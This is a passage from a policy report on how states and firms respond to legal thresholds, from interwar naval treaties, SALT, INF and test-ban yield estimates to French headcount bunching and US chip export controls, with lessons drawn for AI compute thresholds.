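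The navy then reviewed the stability of its whole fleet and rebuilt ships during 1934 and 1935. Another entry in the Failure Knowledge Database links the capsize to the Fourth Fleet incident of 1935, when heavy seas broke the hulls of Japanese warships and the authorities concealed it.

A ship designed to escape a treaty limit can be more dangerous to its crew than the one it replaced. Japan made this ship so small because of the treaty. The navy had wanted a larger one but dropped it to save tonnage. The treaty doesn't fully explain why the ship was unsafe, and the Failure Knowledge Database blames the officers who demanded too many weapons and the shipbuilders who agreed.

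The next naval treaty, in 1936, changed the exemption. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* defines minor war vessels as ships between 100 and 2,000 tons that carry no torpedoes and are designed for no more than 20 knots. A 600-ton boat with torpedo tubes would no longer have been exempt, but Japan had left the talks and did not sign.

### Tonnage that navies declared themselves

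Under the London treaty, each navy reported a new ship's tonnage, dimensions and largest gun within a month of laying the keel, and again on completion. No one had the right to inspect the ships, and exempt ships didn't have to be reported.

Japan declared the Mogami class at 8,500 tons. Military Wiki, which is not a strong source, gives the true design weight as 9,500 tons and the weight on trials as 11,169. The trials figure overstates the deception because it includes some fuel, which the treaty's standard tonnage excluded. A 9,500-ton ship was within the 10,000-ton limit, so Japan had no need to lie about the size of any one ship, but it also had a limit of 100,450 tons for all its cruisers in that group. Declaring four ships at 8,500 tons instead of 9,500 hid 4,000 tons from that total. The class also suffered from instability and cracked welds, so the navy had to add bulges that made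 the ships even heavier.

Italy also misrepresented its ships' tonnage, according to Legion Magazine's *Weasel words, workarounds and loopholes*. The magazine lists this alongside American and British workarounds, but an American officer could at least defend the extra 3,000 tons on Lexington by citing a treaty clause, however strained the reading. A false declaration is evasion, and a better definition of a cruiser would not have stopped it.

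### Launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. A launcher was a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine. Neither side could start building new fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. The United States already had 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement limited the United States to 710 submarine launch tubes and the Soviet Union to 950.

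The negotiators limited launchers largely because they could count them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the parties to some of these treaties relied only on satellites and presumably spies to check compliance. Satellite photographs can show a silo but not how many warheads its missile carries. The treaties therefore used launchers as a proxy for destructive power, which worked well only while each missile carried a single warhead.

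By 1972 the American Minuteman III already carried three warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRV). By 1975 the United States had put Minuteman III into 550 of its silos, which gave it 2,154 warheads on the same 1,054 land-based launchers. It also fitted 31 submarines with Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s. Both countries greatly increased their number of warheads while an agreement froze their number of launchers.

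The United States tested the multiple-warhead Minuteman III in 1968 and deployed it in 1970, two years before SALT I, so the agreement did not cause the move to multiple warheads. One purpose of these warheads was to overwhelm missile defences. A separate treaty signed on the same day as SALT I tightly limited those defences, which should have made the extra warheads less necessary, but the United States deployed them anyway. At most, the freeze made extra warheads more attractive by ruling out extra launchers, and nobody can say how much difference that made. SALT I is mainly a case of drift, because its count was out of date almost as soon as the parties agreed on it.

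The agreement also prohibited either side from converting a silo for a "light" missile into one for a modern "heavy" missile. But the two sides never agreed on what heavy meant. The Americans wanted to set the boundary near the size of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. When the Soviet negotiators refused, the United States issued its own statement that it would consider any missile significantly larger than the SS-11 heavy. The two sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of silos by more than 10 to 15%.

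The Soviet Union then replaced many SS-11s with the SS-19, which could lift three or four times the weight. The much bigger missile could fit in a modestly enlarged silo because the old one had not used all the space. American critics called this a violation, but the United States had little legal basis for saying so, since its statement bound only itself. The SS-19 was in development before the signing, which is probably why the Soviet negotiators had refused the American definition.

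SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, finally defined a heavy missile as one that weighed more at launch, or could deliver more weight, than the heaviest light missile either side had deployed. That was the SS-19, the missile at the centre of the dispute, which now set the upper limit for a light missile. To deal with the warhead problem, SALT II set a separate limit that counted every launcher for any type of missile a country had tested with multiple warheads, whatever each individual missile carried. Limits on the total number of warheads came only with the START treaty of 1991, 19 years after SALT I.

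### Missiles banned on land

The INF Treaty of 1987 went further and eliminated a whole class of weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no ground-launched ballistic or cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Baker describes the treaty's checks as much stronger than those of SALT I. Each side reported the number, type and location of its missiles, and the other confirmed the reports with satellites and on-site inspections.

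The treaty allowed the same missile on a ship or an aircraft. It was a response to missiles based in and around Europe, and the United States wanted to keep its sea-launched Tomahawk. Both sides already had long-range cruise missiles at sea in the 1980s, so the later growth in their number is weak evidence that the treaty pushed missiles from land to sea. In October 2015, small Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 cruise missiles at targets in Syria, about 1,500 km away. Missiles on small ships in an inland sea can do much of what the banned land-based missiles could. However, Russia had other reasons to want them, since they also let a cheap ship hit distant targets.

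The dispute that ended the treaty was about a Russian ground-launched missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed a country to test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had used this exception as cover. He said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which would be legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful alone, but according to Coats, together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

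Russia denied this and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km, just under the limit. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire Tomahawks. The American government has never published the flight data behind its charge, so outsiders have had to rely on its word and that of its NATO allies, who accepted the charge. If the American charge is right, Russia used a lawful exception to hide unlawful evasion.

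Russia also tested a missile around the INF Treaty's upper range limit. In 2012 it flew the RS-26, a new ballistic missile, about 5,800 km, far enough to count as intercontinental and so fall outside the treaty. Most of the missile's other tests were over much shorter distances. The United States did not call this a violation. In November 2024, after the treaty had ended, Russia fired a missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon said it was based on the RS-26.

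Detection worked fairly well. Baker's review finds no known major failures in the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty, and lists the development of a banned type of missile among the violations those systems caught. But INF inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence against Russia came from American intelligence, and the United States could not publish it without revealing how it had been obtained. The United States made its charge public in 2014, failed to change Russia's behaviour, and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later, it fired its own ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 km, using the same type of launcher that Russia had complained about. A country with good sea-launched missiles could evidently adapt one for launch from land quickly.

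China had never signed the treaty. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's large land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had signed it. China wanted those missiles for its own reasons, so this was not displacement, but the missiles gave the United States another reason to leave the treaty.

### Measuring 150 kilotons

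In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The two countries could not measure yields well. The limit would take effect on 31 March 1976, and the United States used some of the time before then to test several larger devices. The treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Because these can look just like weapons tests, the two countries signed another treaty in 1976 that applied the same limit to them.

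Each side estimated the other's yields from earthquake detectors thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists convert the strength of the waves into a magnitude *m*, which rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y*, in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield. A standard fit for the American test site in Nevada has *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81, so a 150-kiloton test there produces a magnitude of about 5.68.

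Two tests with the same yield can produce different seismic magnitudes, because the result depends on the rock around the device, the depth of the hole and the path of the seismic waves. American officials usually gave the uncertainty as a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons meant, with about 95% confidence, that the true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country fired every test at exactly 150 kilotons, about half would appear to break the treaty, and about one in 40 would appear to exceed 300 kilotons.

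Random errors of this kind largely cancel out over many tests. A systematic error does not, and the Soviet estimates had one. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of the waves. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan, is old and cold and lets the waves through. A widely used formula for Semipalatinsk has *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to a test there would have overestimated its yield badly:

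| True yield at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude | Yield according to the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 5.72 | about 170 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | about 320 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | about 470 kilotons |

The American government corrected for the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. At 150 kilotons, the full difference is about 0.4 magnitude units. If a correction covered only half of that, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still be estimated at roughly 270 kilotons.

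In 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous. Two years later the government revised its method for estimating the yields of Soviet tests, which lowered the estimates by about a fifth. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the overall pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union had probably complied, and geology explained much of the apparent cheating.

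The treaty's protocol already required each side to give the other geological data about its test sites and the yields of some past explosions, which would have determined *a* and *b*. But the exchange was to happen only after ratification, and the US Senate did not approve ratification until 1990, 16 years after the treaty was signed, partly because the lack of this data left doubts about verification.

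The two governments broke the deadlock with an experiment in August and September 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at its test site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers run a cable down a hole near the device. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield, with an uncertainty of about 30% instead of a factor of two. A new protocol, signed in June 1990, gave each side the right to take this kind of measurement at tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. Inspectors could also take rock samples at tests above 35 kilotons, and each side could record the larger tests at seismic stations on the other's territory. These rights began well below the limit so that a country could not avoid inspection by announcing a planned yield of 149 kilotons.

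Bomb designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The treaty came into force in December 1990, a few weeks after the last Soviet test, so there were few tests left to measure more accurately.

### A ban defined by purpose

By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It has no minimum quantity and no list of banned substances, so it covers a newly invented poison made for use as a weapon.

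Inspectors can't check everyone's purposes, so the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, and a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it. A state can avoid the routine checks by staying below the schedules' thresholds, but the ban still applies to it.

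Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s, and the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the programme in 1992. The agents were still not on the schedules of controlled chemicals when states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Some accounts say that the Soviet Union designed them to get around the Convention. The dates suggest that this was not the original aim, since the work began long before anyone had written the schedules, though it may have become an advantage later. Governments were also reluctant to add the agents to a public list because that would publish their formulas.

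In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The agent was not listed in the Convention's schedules, but it still counted as a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion. The parties added groups of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first change to the schedules since the Convention came into force. The addition took effect in June 2020.

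Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, found a substance in his blood that was similar in structure to the newly listed agents but not on the list itself. This would have been a legal gap if the ban covered only scheduled chemicals, but the Convention prohibited the poison anyway. Chlorine is not on any schedule either, because water works and factories use it everywhere, but it became a chemical weapon when forces in Syria dropped it on towns.

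A definition based on purpose leaves room for dispute over which purposes are permitted, and violations can be hard to prove. The Convention's permitted purposes include law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol related to the anaesthetic fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia treated this as law enforcement, and the parties to the Convention did not decide until 2021 that using such aerosols was inconsistent with that exception. A country can request an inspection of any site in another country at short notice, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years. The Convention prevents arguments about whether a new poison is covered, but it can't make a government admit to using one, and Russia has denied responsibility for both Novichok attacks.

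### How far the comparison goes

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's 1968 study warned that the interwar treaties could supply a precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument. The warning applies to later treaties too. There are only a few major arms treaties, each with its own politics, so they can show that a kind of displacement is possible but not how often it happens.

The cases are also not a random sample. Historians have written much more about treaties that produced famous disputes than about limits that everyone respected, which makes definitions look more fragile than they are. Cheating that was never discovered biases the sample in the other direction.

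States also choose which limits to accept. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its navy to 35% of Britain's, and the 1968 study points out that this barely constrained it, because German shipyards would have needed many years to build that much anyway. If a country accepts only limits that don't constrain it, its compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to one that did. An AI law is different because it applies to developers whether or not they agree to it.

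The biggest difference is that all of these treaties bound states rather than companies. Japan and the United States could leave treaties they disliked after giving notice, and no court could fine them for false figures. A company can't withdraw from California law, and it has to deal with prosecutors, auditors and employees who may report it. That should make outright evasion harder for a firm than it was for a navy. But a firm can move to another country, and it will drop a costly design more readily than a navy would if a cheaper one earns the same money. Navies built the treaty cruiser partly because their rivals had it, and AI developers may share that motive, but navies didn't have to sell their ships to anyone.

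A treaty that capped training compute, like the one in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), would be closer to these cases because it would bind states. But Baker thought in 2023 that states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. He expected this to change if the risks became more pressing. AI also changes faster than warships did. A cruiser took years to build and stayed in service for 20, so a ten-year-old definition still described most of the ships at sea.

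## Statistical studies of firms near legal thresholds

When thousands of firms sit on either side of a legal threshold, economists can estimate what the firms would have done without it, whereas historians can only argue about what a navy would have built without a treaty.

The usual method is called bunching estimation. A researcher sorts firms into narrow bands by size and fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. Continued across the threshold, the curve estimates how many firms each band would hold if the rule did not exist. The researcher then compares those estimates with the real numbers, as in this invented example:

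| Band | Firms predicted by the curve | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second below the line | 1,050 | 1,050 | 0 |
| Just below the line | 1,000 | 1,300 | +300 |
| Just above the line | 950 | 750 | −200 |
| Second above | 900 | 820 | −80 |
| Third above | 850 | 830 | −20 |
| Fourth above | 800 | 800 | 0 |

The 300 extra firms below the threshold match the 300 missing above it, as we would expect if firms that would have been slightly too large had stayed small. Researchers often use this balance to decide where the gap ends. They typically measure uncertainty by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

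The method assumes that the distribution of firm sizes would be smooth without the rule and that nothing else changes at the threshold. Because it uses recorded sizes, it can't show by itself whether firms changed what they did or only what they recorded.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget) and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and send the government more detailed reports. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated what these duties cost. Their main estimate uses tax records from 2000 for 41,067 manufacturing firms with 10 to 1,000 employees.

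They relied on the fact that firm sizes usually follow a power law, rather than fitting an arbitrary curve. Under a power law, the number of firms with *n* employees is proportional to *n*^−β. They estimated β at 1.8, which implies about 96 firms with 50 employees for every 100 with 49. The actual number drops sharply at 50 and stays unusually low until about 59 employees, with a standard error of 2.1. Above that, the power law resumes, but with about 9% fewer firms of each size than the pattern below 50 would predict.

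Garicano and his co-authors infer from these distortions that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 3.9%. The estimate also depends on how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows, a figure they mostly took from other research. Varying that figure gives estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%. They put the cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

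They also found that firms just below the threshold were more productive than their size would suggest. The notch model predicts this, because some of those firms would have been larger without the threshold.

The analysis so far mostly assumes that firms declare their sizes accurately. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked the declared sizes against social security records, in which employers list each worker. When they recalculated each firm's headcount from these records, using the same definition as the tax form, the spike at 49 disappeared.

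The pattern of errors is hard to explain as honest mistakes. About half of firms declared fewer workers than the records showed even well below the threshold, where they had nothing to gain, but near 50 the share rose to about 70%. Firms that left out exactly one worker were unusually common at a true size of 50, as were firms that left out exactly two at 51, which brought the declared size down to 49 in both cases. The same pattern continued for firms more than 20 workers over the threshold.

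Firms risked little by declaring a false headcount, because the tax office generally didn't use the figure to calculate tax and so didn't check it. The labour code used a different measure, based on full-time equivalents, but unions and employees couldn't see the records they needed to calculate it. They could see the declared headcount, which was public for many firms. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the labour code's measure reached 50. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents, well above the threshold of 50, had filed no report of a works council election.

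Garicano and his co-authors considered false reporting and doubted that it mattered much. France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and workers are harder to hide than revenue. They also found that investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But under-reporting could produce part of this pattern, because dividing a firm's true investment by too few workers overstates the ratio. The same problem affects their finding on productivity.

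The later study, IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, is more convincing about the spike itself because it has a second source for the same quantity. It doesn't show that the rules cost firms little, and it notes that firms would hardly bother to avoid rules that cost nothing. But firms that declared 49 workers actually grew about as much afterwards as those that declared 50 or more, which suggests that the threshold held back growth less than the tax records imply. The study therefore urges caution about cost estimates that assume full compliance.

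Some firms may also have split themselves up. The break at 50 is weaker when Garicano and colleagues combine the subsidiaries of each business group, which could mean that some groups kept their subsidiaries small on purpose. But splitting can't explain all of the break, because it also appears among independent firms.

Even an honest count could be disputed. In one case, workers claimed a share of profits for 2005, and two auditors disagreed about whether their employer had been large enough to owe it. For November 2004, one counted 50.31 workers and the other 49.98. France's highest civil court settled the dispute in 2017.

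### Cars that gained 110 kilograms

A car's weight is much harder to misreport than a headcount, since anyone can weigh the car. Japan sets fuel-economy targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier, so a manufacturer can get an easier target by adding a little weight to a car just below a step.

In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) used data from 2001 onwards to show that Japanese cars clustered at the weights where the fuel-economy target dropped. They estimate that the rule led manufacturers to make 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg. When the government changed the steps during the study period, the clusters moved to the new weights. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the clustering, because a weight that happened to suit engineers or buyers would have stayed popular.

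The extra weight worked against the rule's purpose, since heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put this safety cost at around $1 billion a year, a rough estimate based on research on weight and road deaths and a standard money value for a life.

The study doesn't conclude that the targets should have ignored weight. A single target for all cars would have been much more expensive for makers of large cars to meet. In the study's simulations, weight-based targets also did better than a single target when companies couldn't trade credits with each other, though a single target with trading did better still.

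Regulators in Japan and the United States mistakenly treated a car's size or weight as fixed when they set the slope of their standards by fitting a line to the cars already on the market. Ito and Sallee show that this slope would be the best choice only if manufacturers never changed size or weight in response. Legislators who took AI thresholds from a chart of existing models would make the same assumption about compute.

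### American banks below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put extra duties on US banks with more than $10 billion in assets and heavier ones on those with $50 billion or more. Banks above $10 billion had to run their own stress tests, came under a new consumer regulator and earned less on each debit card payment. Congress raised the $50 billion threshold in 2018.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated the cost of these rules from the number of banks that kept their assets just below the thresholds. They found the cost substantial but well below what banks had reported. Banks had a reason to exaggerate the cost in their complaints about regulation, but holding back growth costs them money, so their behaviour is better evidence. AI developers' own estimates of compliance costs deserve the same suspicion.

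The banking data also cover fewer firms than the French data. Only about a hundred American banks had more than $10 billion in assets in the years after the Act, and a few dozen had more than $50 billion, so a handful of mergers can change the distribution of banks near a threshold.

Banks report their assets every quarter and regulators examine the figures, which makes lying harder than it was for French employers. But banks can still shrink temporarily before their assets are measured. The limit on debit card fees depends on a bank's assets at the end of the year, so a bank that reaches $10.2 billion in the summer can sell loans before 31 December to get back under the threshold. The stress-test rule used a four-quarter average, which is harder to manipulate this way.

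### Imports after the Kyoto Protocol

Studies of movement across borders need a different design because there is no size threshold for firms to cluster just below. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most industrialised countries accepted limits on greenhouse gas emissions, while developing countries did not. If emissions shifted to countries without limits, which is known as leakage, countries with limits would import goods from them that they used to make themselves.

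Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, calculated the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods that countries traded, including their parts and materials. They compared how this changed between pairs of countries as some took on Kyoto commitments. A commitment raised the carbon content of a country's imports from uncommitted countries by about 8%, and the emissions per unit of those imports by about 3%. Their earlier paper, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), found that commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7% but left the carbon footprint, which counts imports, roughly unchanged. Taken literally, this would mean that leakage cancelled nearly all of the reduction.

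That reading is probably too strong. The estimate of no change in the footprint has a margin of error, and countries chose whether to accept a limit, so those that did may have been moving away from heavy industry anyway. The 2012 paper tries to correct for this by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit, on the assumption that joining the court reflects a general willingness to join treaties and has no direct effect on emissions. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 also complicates the result because it increased imports from a large country without a limit at about the time others were ratifying Kyoto.

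Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, caused leakage. They too looked at trade and the carbon emitted in producing traded goods, but they measured the cost that the market imposed on each industry instead of whether a country had signed a treaty.

The two results are compatible. Carbon prices were low for much of the period, and the EU gave many manufacturers free permits because it feared they would leave. For most of them, the rule probably cost less than moving. The European result is therefore good evidence that a cheap rule causes little leakage, but weak evidence about the effect of an expensive one.

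### Splitting cash payments

American law addresses people who split cash transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. Banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government. If a bank knows that several transactions on the same day are by or for the same person, it must add them together, so three deposits of $4,000 count as one of $12,000.

This does not catch someone who uses several banks or spreads the deposits over a week. Since 1986, breaking up transactions to avoid the report has therefore been a separate crime, called structuring, even when the money is legal. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, withdrew his own money in amounts below $10,000 after his bank asked about larger withdrawals, and went to prison for structuring in 2016.

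Proving the purpose of a split can be difficult. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and learned that it would have to report a large cash payment. He then went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew it was illegal to split payments to avoid a report. Congress removed that requirement within the year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a person meant to avoid the report.

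The offence also catches people the law was not really meant for. In 2017 the inspector general for the US tax service reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the service had seized money, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. In 2019 Congress barred the service from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from a crime or the owner was hiding a crime other than structuring.

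A similar law for compute structuring would need both a rule that adds up the compute used in related training runs and an offence of deliberately splitting them. The rule would require no proof of intent, but it would work only if someone could see all the runs. The offence could reach runs that no single cloud provider sees, but a laboratory's purpose would be harder to prove than Ratzlaf's because laboratories often have ordinary engineering reasons to train in stages.

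### Why the method does not yet work for AI

A researcher could look for bunching at 10^25 or 10^26 operations today using public estimates of training compute, such as Epoch AI's, but the result would have little value whether or not bunching appeared.

There are too few AI models for a statistical study to reliably detect bunching just below a threshold. Suppose three models would fall just below the threshold if there were no law, and a researcher finds six. Chance alone would produce six or more about one time in twelve. If the expected number were 300, as it might be in a study of French firms, an excess of about 12% would stand out. Even if there are roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027, as projected, only a few would be close to the threshold.

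The compute figures are also too rough for this kind of study. In the French study, the typical error in firm size was about 13%. When Garicano and colleagues drew the same kind of distribution with a typical error of about 65%, the effect of the rule became almost impossible to see. Many developers don't publish their compute totals, and outside estimates for their models can easily be wrong by more than 65%.

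AI compute also has no stable distribution to fit a curve to. The power law for French firms looked much the same from year to year, but the compute used for the largest models has been growing several-fold a year. A chart from 2023 would have shown models below 10^26 and none above it because the technology had not yet got that far, but the pattern would have looked the same as perfect avoidance.

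Some of the findings probably apply to AI developers, who have similar incentives and better legal advice. Regulated parties respond to sharp thresholds even when the cost of crossing them is modest, and they choose the cheapest response, whether that means misreporting a number, making a car heavier or selling loans in December. The size of the response does not carry over, because it depends on what each option costs, and a frontier laboratory's options are very different from a French manufacturer's.

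Close study of individual cases would be more informative for now. Comparing the budget a developer approved before training with the run it carried out could show whether it cut back and why. Researchers could also check a developer's declared total against a cloud provider's record of the computing it supplied, much as social security records provided a check on the French tax forms.

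## How chip export controls moved designs and computing

US export controls on AI chips are the closest example so far of a numerical AI threshold that companies have an incentive to avoid. The controls date from October 2022, and Nvidia publishes the specifications of most chips it sells, with few enough designs to examine individually. The controls limit a chip's speed, in operations per second, while SB 53 and the EU AI Act count the total operations used to train a model. A developer with slower chips can still reach any total by using more of them or training for longer. The controls can therefore only make training compute slower and more expensive for Chinese developers to obtain.

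### Two measurements of a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the controls, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length makes different number formats comparable, since most AI chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. BIS doesn't count the doubled speed that manufacturers advertise for data in which half the numbers are zero.

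Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100's area is 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4.

The table applies both formulas to Nvidia's specifications. The H20 appears to be an H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, so the table uses the H100's area to calculate the H20's density. Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and memory bandwidth is how fast it reads its own memory.

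| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

### From the A100 to the H20

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 (under an earlier name for the same calculation) and an interconnect speed of at least 600 GB/s. These figures closely matched the A100, then the most widely used AI chip. Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by lowering just one of them. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 GB/s but the same processing performance. The H800 followed in 2023, also with its interconnect cut to 400 GB/s and no loss of processing performance.

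Slower links matter because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineering can make up for some of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, though training on any chip would have required some of this work.

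BIS revised the controls in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to The National Law Review (2023), the revision dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and covered any chip that exceeded either the old performance figure or a new density figure. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that the density figure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. Halving a chip's size halves its total processing performance (TPP) but leaves its density unchanged.

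The top tier of the new rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily describes a lower tier that covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS added this tier because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

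Nvidia then designed three chips, each just under a different limit. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400, the L20 had a density of about 3.14 against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540 against a limit of 1,600. Three chips are far too few for a bunching study, but the designs are good evidence of intent, because there is little commercial reason to disable most of an expensive H100 except to get it under a legal limit.

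The H20 kept a high memory bandwidth, which the new rule didn't measure. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new fragment of text, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 GB. An H20 can read that about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could be slightly faster for a single user. Serving many users at once needs more arithmetic, which favours the H100. In training, which depends mainly on arithmetic, the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast.

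In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

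### The H200 and a higher limit

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The new TPP limit is almost nine times the 2,400 that the H20 was designed to stay under, and it is high enough to include products already on sale. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre services company Introl, calculates a TPP of 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, less than 1% below the limit.

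According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the new policy capped exports at half the volume sold to US customers for domestic use, required independent testing in the United States and imposed a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the country on the way to China.

Few chips reached mainland China, mostly because Beijing limited imports. In July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. By then, around 600,000 H200s were in storage in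 Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

### Renting chips in South-East Asia

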